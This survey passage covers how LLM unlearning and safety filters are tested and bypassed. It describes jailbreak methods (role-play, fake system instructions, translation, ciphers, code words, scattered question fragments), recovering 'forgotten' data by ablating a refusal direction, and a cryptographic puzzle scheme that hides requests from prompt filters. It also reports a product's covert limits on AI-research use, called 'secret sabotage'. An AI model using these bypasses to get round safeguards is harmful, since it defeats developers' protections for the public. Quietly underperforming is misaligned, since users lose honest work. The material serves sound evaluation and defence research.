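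Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, compared filters and prompts with unlearning on three tests. One test used 300 questions about Harry Potter, with GPT-4 rating how familiar a model seemed with the books. Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to forget the books. Thaker and colleagues instead used the original model and, before each question, instructed it to answer as if it had never known the series.

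The instruction halved the familiarity score, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. The instruction worked better on larger models and best on GPT-4, which refused to answer. But it also cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option test of everyday reasoning, from 58 to 19 percent, which is worse than guessing. Fine-tuning for 120 steps lowered accuracy only to 56 percent.

On TOFU, an instruction of this kind did not change the model's answers. The model usually repeated the original answers word for word, perhaps because fine-tuning on thousands of fixed answers had weakened its tendency to follow instructions. Thaker and colleagues therefore tried four filters on the output. Two were language models asked whether the text contained information about anyone on a list of authors to be forgotten. The third was a classifier trained on TOFU, and the fourth searched for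 the authors' names.

In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of questions about forgotten authors that the system declined to answer. The second is the percentage of questions about other authors that it answered correctly.

| Output filter | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.0 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 99.6 | 92.2 / 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.5 / 75.3 | 99.5 / 9.9 | 92.5 / 21.2 |
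| Trained classifier | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 97 / 93 |
| Keyword search | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 92 / 100 |

The keyword search made no mistakes on the 1 percent split. Its misses on the larger splits came from answers that didn't repeat the author's name. In a later paper, *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched the question as well as the answer. The filter then caught everything on the first two splits and 99.7 percent on the third, where one question and answer gave only a surname.

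WMDP needed a different filter because its answers are single letters, which give an output filter nothing to inspect. Thaker and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to classify whether each question was suitable for a general college exam. If a question was unsuitable, they instructed the main model to give a random wrong answer. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 64 to 48 percent, compared with 31 percent after unlearning with RMU. The filter did less damage to related knowledge, with a virology score of 48 percent compared with 26 percent for RMU. Instructing the model to answer incorrectly if a question could help to create a weapon reduced biology accuracy about as much as the filter did, but lowered the general MMLU score from 58 to 46 percent.

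These tests assume that the user has only prompt access and is "honest but curious", meaning they may ask about a forgotten author but won't try to trick the system. Thaker and colleagues argue that this is the relevant case for privacy, since nobody can withdraw personal data from a model whose earlier weights are already public. That is a fair defence of filters for deletion requests, but it doesn't apply to misuse, where the user is often dishonest.

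The perfect score also has more to do with TOFU than with keyword filters, because nearly every question or answer names exactly one author, and nobody else in the data shares that name. Filtering a real person with a common name, such as John Smith, would be much harder.

Translating questions can get them past one of these filters, a trained classifier. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) retested it on the 1 percent split. It refused all the questions about the forgotten authors in English, 80 percent in French and 20 percent in Russian. In their own filter, a language model identifies what the forgotten questions have in common and writes readable rules, such as a description of a topic to refuse. For each new question, a multilingual embedding model finds the closest rules, and a language model decides whether any applies.

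This filter refused between 95 and 100 percent of the forgotten-author questions in French, Portuguese and Russian. It did equally well when the prompt told the model to play an unrestricted character or to ignore its rules, but it also wrongly refused between 7 and 13 percent of questions about other authors. Neither jailbreak was adapted to the filter, so these results are much stronger evidence that it handles ordinary rewording than that it resists a determined attacker.

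### When a filter counts as unlearning

A fixed refusal fails TOFU's own standard, because a model that had never learned about an author would be unlikely to refuse. It would probably invent an answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, tried to imitate such a model without changing any weights. Their system works in three steps:

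1. A small classifier estimates the probability that the prompt concerns something the model should forget.
2. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system alters the first number in each token's embedding.
3. The unchanged model answers this damaged prompt.

The alteration has one adjustable strength, σ. Developers choose it by measuring the distance d between the system's scores and those expected from a retrained model. They try a slightly larger and a slightly smaller strength, then move σ in the better direction:

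slope = [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ

new σ = σ − η × slope

Here μ is the size of the trial change and η sets the size of the step. Suppose σ is 10 and μ is 1. If d is 0.30 at strength 11 and 0.34 at strength 9, the slope is −0.02, and with η at 50 the new σ is 11. The search doesn't need the model's gradients, so it takes little computation even for very large models. Liu and colleagues applied the method to 100 models with up to 236 billion parameters. If no retrained model exists, they use a stand-in for its scores, such as the score from guessing on a multiple-choice test.

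Embedding-Corrupted Prompts aims for "weak unlearning", which means matching a retrained model's outputs without regard to its weights. If it fully met this goal, a user who can only send prompts could not tell it from a retrained model. But someone who holds the model file can skip the classifier, as with any other filter. The method is therefore a filter, though one that is harder to detect, and Łucki and colleagues treated it as a filter.

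Damaging the prompt instead of refusing has some value for privacy, because if a model refuses only for certain people, users can tell who asked to be forgotten. But with a damaged prompt, the model may invent a false biography of a real person. Thaker and colleagues say it is still unclear which is preferable. The answer probably depends on the person; someone who wants to hide an old conviction, for example, is unlikely to want the model to invent another.

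Liu and colleagues' method also depends on its classifier, and in the first version of their paper the WMDP classifier had learned an irrelevant cue. The testing software put a phrase naming the subject before each question. Many of the harmless exams had "college" in their names and the hazardous ones didn't, so the classifier could separate them perfectly by that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the phrase, its accuracy fell to 37 percent, worse than chance. A later version of the paper trains the classifier on synthetic questions and uses the real test questions only for the evaluation.

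### Questions about two authors at once

Each TOFU question concerns either a forgotten author or a retained one, which suits any method that sorts questions into two groups. Thaker and colleagues combined two questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. As hoped, the retrained model made up an answer about the author it had never seen and answered correctly about the other.

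When a prompt combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author, a model trained to refuse through preference optimization declined to answer either. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts answered both correctly in one printed example, revealing information about the forgotten author. More often, it treated the whole prompt as forbidden, which also worsened the answer about the retained author. Gradient ascent handled combined questions better, but its answers about retained authors were already worse before the questions were combined.

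The same weakness affects RMU. Thaker and colleagues took harmless exam questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes Covid-19, leaving the correct option in place. The original model did slightly better on the changed questions, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by 28 percent. A student could cause this kind of failure by mentioning the virus, without intending an attack.

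Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, designed a method called EASE for such mixed cases. It leaves the main model unchanged and corrects the score that it gives each possible next token:

corrected score = main model's score − β₁ × deletion assistant's score + β₂ × compensation assistant's score

The assistants are two shortened copies of the model with a little extra training. The deletion assistant is trained on data about the forgotten authors and the retained authors most similar to them. The compensation assistant is trained only on data about those similar retained authors, so adding its score restores what subtracting the deletion assistant's score should not have removed. The numbers β₁ and β₂ set the strength of each correction.

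An earlier method, ULD, also subtracts an assistant's scores, but has no second assistant to limit the damage. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, reported that ULD reached a Forget Quality of 0.99 on the 1 percent split. Like Safe Latent Diffusion for images, both methods steer the output during generation, and anyone with the original model can leave the correction out.

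Cong and colleagues tested EASE on 232 questions that each asked about a forgotten and a retained author. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, allowing for gaps. EASE lowered the overlap with the forgotten author's details from 0.374 to 0.245 and kept the overlap for the retained author at about 0.26. The retrained model scored 0.282 on the forgotten details even though it was never trained on them, because some overlap is unavoidable when answers follow a common pattern.

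### Six unlearning methods and eight kinds of attack

In August 2026, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft reported in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* that high Forget Quality does little to prevent attacks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all the TOFU authors and applied six methods to it. Four of the methods change the model's weights: NPO and RMU, which were also used in the tests on hazardous biology, and two modified versions of NPO.

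SimNPO drops NPO's comparison with the original model. Its loss for an unwanted answer is

L = (2/β) × log(1 + exp(β × ℓ + δ))

where ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token, and β and δ are settings. The push against the answer is proportional to 2σ(βℓ + δ), where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With β at 2 and δ at 0, this factor is about 0.9 when the tokens have a typical probability of 90 percent, and 0.005 when it is 5 percent. Training therefore eases off once an answer has become improbable in itself, and the average keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. AltPO instead adds a reward for plausible alternative answers, so that the model has something sensible to say in place of the forgotten fact.

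The remaining two methods do not change the model's weights. SPUL learns a few artificial embeddings and puts them before every prompt. ICUL puts examples before the question, including correct answers about retained authors and a wrong answer to the question itself.

Gupta and colleagues attacked only the four fine-tuned models, using the 40 questions of the 1 percent split. The eight kinds of attack were role-play, claims of authority, fake system instructions, direct questions, hypothetical scenarios, multiple choice, requests for step-by-step reasoning, and text for the model to complete. When an attempt failed, a second language model rewrote the prompt and tried again. A judge, also a language model, rated from 0 to 1 how much of the true answer the response revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

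| Method | Forget Quality | Direct questions | Multiple choice | Average of all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

Without unlearning, the average was 87.5 percent. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes the findings as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

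The researchers left out the two prompt-based methods because their Forget Quality fell to almost zero on larger forget sets. SPUL's score fell from 0.266 to 0.006 and then 0.001, and ICUL's from 0.405 to 0.088 and then 0.006. But the test also gets stricter as the number of questions grows. Calculations from these scores show that both methods moved closer to the ideal, the retrained model, as the forget set grew. The largest gap shrank from about 0.23 to 0.17 and then 0.14 for SPUL, and from 0.20 to about 0.12 for ICUL. There was a better reason to exclude SPUL, which left the model roughly half as useful on other questions as the fine-tuned methods did. That reason did not apply to ICUL, and comparing prompts with fine-tuning under attack would have been more informative than including a fourth fine-tuned model.

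### How much of the leak is guessing

The direct questions succeeded 80 percent of the time on average, slightly more often than the eight attacks taken together. A direct prompt told the model only to answer fully from its training data, though the second model could reword the prompt after a failure. The attacks' framings therefore added little. Either the unlearned models still answer nearly plain questions about the forgotten authors, or the judge counts too many answers as leaks.

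There is good evidence of the second problem. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with seven of them. In one disagreement, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. The judge gave this answer 0.739 out of 1, so even a much higher threshold would have counted it as a leak.

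The researchers also compared the judge with ROUGE-L and found a correlation of 0.924 across 1,280 answers. This does little to validate the judge, because ROUGE-L measures word overlap and has the same flaw. The invented answer about the parents shares 11 of the reference's 14 words in the right order. It lacks only "florist", "game" and "developer", which make up the entire secret.

Other answers were correct but easy to guess. Gupta and colleagues illustrate their main finding with SimNPO, which had a Forget Quality of 0.999 but still revealed that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti came from Kuwait City. "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti", and GPT-4 had chosen the name to fit the birthplace. One of the audited leaks was that the same author is male, which can also be guessed without reading his biography.

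The researchers could have fixed this by running the same attacks on a model that never learned these authors. They needed such a model to calculate Forget Quality, but they report no attacks on it. If it also "leaked" 70 percent of the time, the results for NPO and SimNPO would be close to perfect unlearning, but if it leaked 20 percent of the time, they would be a serious failure. Readers can't tell from the published figures which is the case.

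Some of the leaks are certainly real, because chance can't explain them. In the audit, an AltPO model named the Prix Goncourt as Al-Kuwaiti's award, and an NPO model repeated word for word a 27-word answer about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. The leaks also differed between methods. For the same question and attack, the judge's scores correlated only weakly between unlearned models, at 0.29 at most. If the leaks were all easy guesses, the same questions should have leaked from every model. The study is therefore decent evidence that these methods leave information behind, but a poor measure of how much.

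Translated questions produced far fewer leaks, 33 out of 1,116. However, the researchers asked these questions plainly and used a different measure, counting a leak when the ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, so it may also miss correct answers in another language. That seems to be why no leaks were recorded in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

The keyword search that Thaker and colleagues used as a filter on questions and answers would have blocked all ten audited prompts. The attacks change the framing but keep the question, so every prompt still contains the author's full name. An attacker who knew about the filter could easily describe the author without the name and ask for an answer that also omits it. Nobody seems to have tested the filters and the unlearned models against the same adaptive attacks on TOFU, so it's unclear which would withstand them better.

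### Priming the model with true facts

In November 2026, Cong and colleagues published an attack on TOFU that did include a model retrained without the forgotten authors. They gave each model two true facts about an author, then asked for a third. In one version, the facts came as example questions and answers before the real question. In the other, the user mentioned them earlier in the conversation. The table shows the ROUGE-L overlap with the correct answer on the 40 questions of the 1 percent split.

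| Model | Facts as examples | Facts in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.411 | 0.429 |
| SimNPO | 0.486 | 0.544 |
| NPO | 0.312 | 0.266 |
| ULD | 0.268 | 0.267 |
| EASE | 0.238 | 0.251 |

The retrained model reached about four fifths of the original model's score without being trained on the authors, so only the remaining fifth can indicate retained information about them. SimNPO recovered about three quarters of that fifth when the facts came as examples, and slightly more than all of it when they came in conversation. This is much stronger evidence against SimNPO than its 74.7 percent in the other study, though it is based on 40 questions about two authors.

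The control also makes the 0.2 threshold in Gupta and colleagues' study look very low. Their judge's scores follow word overlap closely, so a model never trained on the fictitious authors would probably have passed the threshold on many questions. The two facts in Cong and colleagues' prompts may raise the overlap somewhat, so the comparison is only rough.

NPO, ULD and EASE all scored well below the retrained model. Cong and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but they define unlearning as producing a model that predicts what the retrained one would. By that definition, these methods suppress too much. They seem to block even ordinary guesses and the reuse of facts that the user has just supplied. This may be harmless for privacy, but it is an error under TOFU's stated goal, and an attacker who could compare the unlearned and retrained models could tell which authors someone had tried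 to remove.

SimNPO had the highest Forget Quality of any method, 0.99, on the 5 percent split with Llama-2-7B. But when Cong and colleagues compared whole distributions of Truth Ratios using another statistic, SimNPO was further from the retrained model than ULD or EASE. A Forget Quality near 1 is therefore not enough to establish that two models behave alike.

### LUNAR and the redirected answer

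LUNAR, which Shen and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a model to say it can't answer questions about the forget set. It changes one weight matrix in one layer so that these questions lead to the internal states the model normally has when it can't answer. The answers stay fluent, unlike the gibberish that RMU can produce. However, Pan and Wang found that after Llama-3-8B had unlearned the three WMDP subjects one after another, its general MMLU score had fallen from 61 to 28 percent, along with a drop in hazardous biology accuracy from 70 to 28 percent.

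A red-teaming project has since attacked a LUNAR version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned invented legal contracts. The model answered correctly about 5 percent of the time when asked once, but in 16 attempts it gave at least one correct answer to about 30 percent of the questions. A test that samples one answer per question therefore misses most of the questions that leak. If each question had an independent 5 percent chance on each attempt, the figure after 16 attempts would have been 56 percent, so the leaks must have been concentrated in certain questions.

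The project then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that overlapped with the correct ones. After five passes through the data, the model's first answer was correct 60 percent of the time. Most of the weight changes were in layers before the one that LUNAR had edited, so training may have bypassed the edit. But the reward depends on the correct answers, so it also gives the model information about them. Running the same training on a model that had never seen the contracts would show how much of the 60 percent came from the reward.

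Another attack avoids this problem. It compares the model's internal states for questions it declines with those for questions it answers, much like the search for the refusal direction in chat models. The difference was largest in layer 22, the layer that LUNAR had changed. Partly removing the direction of this difference brought back 45 percent of the answers, without the original weights or any training. A similar operation that used the original weights for comparison restored all the answers. A direction that separates "I don't know" from an ordinary answer can't contain the terms of dozens of contracts, so the model must still have held them.

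## Constitutional Classifiers: filters around a language model

The filters that Thaker and colleagues tried on the fictitious authors only had to handle honest users. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built Constitutional Classifiers to stop users who try hard to get forbidden answers. One classifier screens the prompt, and another screens the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first tests.

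Constitutional Classifiers are meant to block universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. An amateur needs correct instructions for many steps and usually can't tell when an answer is wrong, so an occasional answer helps much less than a method that nearly always works. If a process has ten steps and the attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation and stress that it is only illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't find a missing step elsewhere, such as in a textbook.

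### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that define forbidden and allowed content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed categories include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, which keeps the classifiers from flagging every mention of chemistry.

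The researchers turn these rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Other programs translate these examples, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The researchers fine-tune language models to tell harmful from harmless content, using all these examples and a pool of ordinary requests from contractors.

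Developers can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples. The paper includes the rules on chemical weapons, so outsiders can read what the classifiers should block, unlike with Stable Diffusion's image filter.

### Stopping an answer halfway

Chat assistants show an answer while the model is still writing it. The output classifier therefore estimates, after every token, the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

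The system can't reverse that decision, and the training takes this into account. The prediction after token t is

p_t = (1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × (largest σ(z) so far)

where z_t is the classifier's raw score, σ turns it into a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. Suppose the probabilities for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With ω at 0, the third prediction is 0.2. With ω at 1 it is 0.7, because a system with a threshold of 0.5 would already have stopped at the second token. If the answer is harmless, this single false alarm now raises the training loss at every later token, so the classifier learns to avoid such spikes. Starting with ω at 1 could make training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token would then affect the weights.

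### Paid attackers against a strict prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs paid bug-hunting programmes, to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by a prototype of the classifiers. About 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A language model scored each answer against a list of expected points, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

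The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gives, no report contained answers to more than five.

Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the scoring rather than in the classifiers. Some replaced the question with a vague, innocent-sounding one, and others produced very long answers that happened to include many of the expected points. The scores therefore probably overstate how much leaked. One report seemed to beat all ten questions because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered.

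However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was useless as a product.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against systems with fewer safeguards. This is one of the few direct comparisons of refusal training with filters:

| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | about 16% |
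| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and the prompt classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The filters stopped most of the attacks that refusal training let through. The prototype's strict thresholds explain some of this, but probably not most of it. An improved version let through fewer of the same prompts while refusing about 1.74 percent of ordinary traffic. But nobody had attacked that version directly, and participants would have adapted their prompts to it.

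### Automated tests and the public challenge

The researchers then trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons that needed less compute, and tested them with thousands of machine-generated jailbreak prompts, including types absent from the training data. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, 86 percent of these prompts succeeded when the model had only refusal training, compared with 4.4 percent when the classifiers were added.

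Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase was not statistically significant, but it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7 percent.

The low refusal rate was thus measured on one system, while the thousands of hours of human attacks were made on another. A further test was a public challenge from February 3 to 10, 2025, in which 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody got past all eight. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case. It paid the four $55,000 in total. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and harmless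 code words for sensitive terms.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a live service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. Still, a few skilled people beat the system within a week using only prompts.

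### Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) identify two kinds of attack that got past the first design. In the first, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as computer code, and has the model reassemble it. In the second, the attacker has the model answer in riddles or code words. The output classifier had no access to the prompt, so it couldn't interpret the code words.

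Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly when asked normally, but 32.3 percent under one attack of this type and 49 percent under another. This difference is bad for the defender because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that weaken the model less.

The new design uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It takes 50 percent more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce the compute needed, the researchers put a model about a third of the size in front of it, which checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10 percent of the total. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about 0.33 and the large one adds an average of 0.1 × 1, for a total of about 0.43. Many false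 alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag only triggers a closer check, not a refusal.

The final version replaces the small model with a linear probe, which reads the hidden states that Claude computes anyway while writing its answer. For each token, the probe calculates

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

where ψ_t is the list of hidden states from all layers, and W and b come from training. Like the refusal direction in chat models, W is a direction in the model's activations. Circuit breakers retrain a model to disrupt its harmful states, while a probe only detects them. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

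Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The first averages the scores of 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the spike doesn't cause an alarm. The second weights each position in the training loss by

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ / τ)

where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ at 1, positions that score −3 and 2 get weights of 0.007 and 0.993. This matters because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful answer may begin with a harmless paragraph. The weighting lets the probe rate that paragraph as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, it concentrates the penalty on the worst false alarm.

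The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the system combines their scores for the exchanges that the probe sends to the classifier, about 5.5 percent of traffic. The table compares the four designs. Compute is measured relative to the older pair of classifiers, and a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer at least six of the eight test questions in at least half the usual detail.

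| Design | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks, but would produce one or none by chance about 12 percent of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the rewards for attackers changed between tests. The paper compares the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent in the 2025 study, but the older classifiers in the table already had a rate of only 0.073 percent.

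In over 1,700 hours of attacks, no participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version. For the version with the small model, participants in the bounty programme had also found no jailbreak that produced answers matching those of an unprotected model on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did so with considerable effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute later reported an automated way to bypass classifiers of this kind.

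### Why most alarms are false

If harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter flags more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter detects 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. The filter would then flag 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

- Harmful requests caught: 0.95 × 100 = 95
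- Harmless requests flagged: 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flagged requests that are harmful: 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9 percent

About 98 percent of the flagged requests were harmless, and five harmful requests still got through. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05 percent would leave about 500 false alarms, and 16 percent of the flagged requests would be harmful. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would catch only five more harmful requests and barely change that share.

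A single flag is therefore a poor reason to suspend someone, but repeated flags are more informative. If false alarms were independent, a harmless user who sent 20 requests would have about one chance in 7,500 of getting three or more flags. An attacker who keeps rewording a forbidden question would quickly get more than three flags. In practice, false alarms are not independent. A virologist asks about viruses every day and can be flagged repeatedly, so someone still has to look at the conversations.

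Since June 2026, Anthropic has used a method called self-assessment to help choose which conversations people review. After Claude answers, the system prompts it to rate the conversation's safety and its priority for human review. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the text. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. That rate would be high for a filter that blocks answers, but reviewers can start with the most serious cases. The method also found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

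### Can a prompt filter catch everything?

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work. In their proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not.

The puzzle is to calculate

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

which means squaring r over and over, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 55, ten squarings lead to 16. Someone who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can take a shortcut. They replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which is 24, and reach 16 in five multiplications. For large numbers, the shortcut takes a moment and the long way takes as long as the puzzle's author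 wishes. Cryptographers believe that no other shortcut exists and that extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the previous one.

The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle, solves it with the shortcut, and uses the solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A program that writes innocent prompts normally makes random choices between words, and the attacker uses these bits to make the choices instead.
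3. The filter sees a prompt that it can't distinguish from an innocent one.
4. The model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle the long way, decrypts the request and answers it.

The proof rests on several assumptions. Puzzles of this kind must exist, and harmless prompts must be varied enough to hide the bits. The filter must be much faster than the model and have no access to its internal workings during use. Ball and colleagues defend the assumption about speed by asking why anyone would rely on an untrusted model if they had a trusted filter that was just as capable. The model must also look for hidden puzzles and follow what it finds. The researchers built such a model for the proof and concede that its behaviour is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks.

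The theorem therefore doesn't show that every chat model has this weakness. Like the attack in the theorem, though, the attacks on the first Constitutional Classifiers relied on the model decoding what the filter could not. The theorem doesn't apply to probes, because they read the model's hidden states, or to self-assessment, because the model itself does the checking.

An output filter could recognise the answer to the hidden request, because the model in the proof gives it in plain text. Ball and colleagues have a second theorem for output filters, but it concerns answers whose harm is extremely hard to detect, such as a business plan with a subtly discriminatory effect. They accept that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Readable instructions for a weapon are much closer to that case, although a hidden request could also ask for an encrypted answer.

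Companies can also monitor accounts, because attackers who look for a disguise by trial and error leave a record of their failures. Neither measure restores a guarantee, but a filter is still worthwhile if most attackers give up, or if the company notices the rest before they get what they want.

### Filters in use on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic follows this reasoning with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The company considers a complete defence against universal jailbreaks probably impossible and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. At launch, it kept all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Since September, it has let eligible business customers use the model without data retention. Understanding AI's article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces the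 approach to the two papers on classifiers.

When the classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it instead, and the system notifies the user. The classifiers also cover distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing model. Fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered a switch. The January system refused a much smaller share, 0.05 percent of requests, but a session can contain many requests and the filters now cover far more subjects. A weaker answer also inconveniences users less than a refusal.

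OpenAI also filters in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its first stage only checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, while Anthropic's first stage already looks for jailbreak attempts.

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and a harmful one normally scores 0.8. A disguise that lowers the score to 0.6 gets past a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many jailbreaks only unblock requests inside this margin, and so give an attacker little of value.

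Before the launch, more than 1,000 hours of paid attacks on the cybersecurity filters produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite the filters. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

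Anthropic found that the bypass had given access to no special capability, since several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. The company could fix this within weeks because it controls the filter, and every user gets the new version at once. Nobody could update copies of a model that people have already downloaded in this way.

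The biology filter was the least precise, and at launch it blocked almost everything on the subject, because Anthropic did not want to delay the model until a better filter was ready. In August the company rewrote the rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. This cut the number of switches to a weaker model by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People can now ask about their lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5.

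Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a similar change for cybersecurity in the next version, with about 60 percent fewer interventions per session for programmers. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs to exploit them, so the figure does not measure accuracy alone. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's documentation that Fable 5.1's filters are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

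Users can see when these filters act. If they turn off the automatic switch, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they can reword it. For some subjects, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests that the filters block before an answer begins, to make coordinated attacks more expensive. By contrast, Fable 5 originally had covert limits on its use for AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew them within days after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage".

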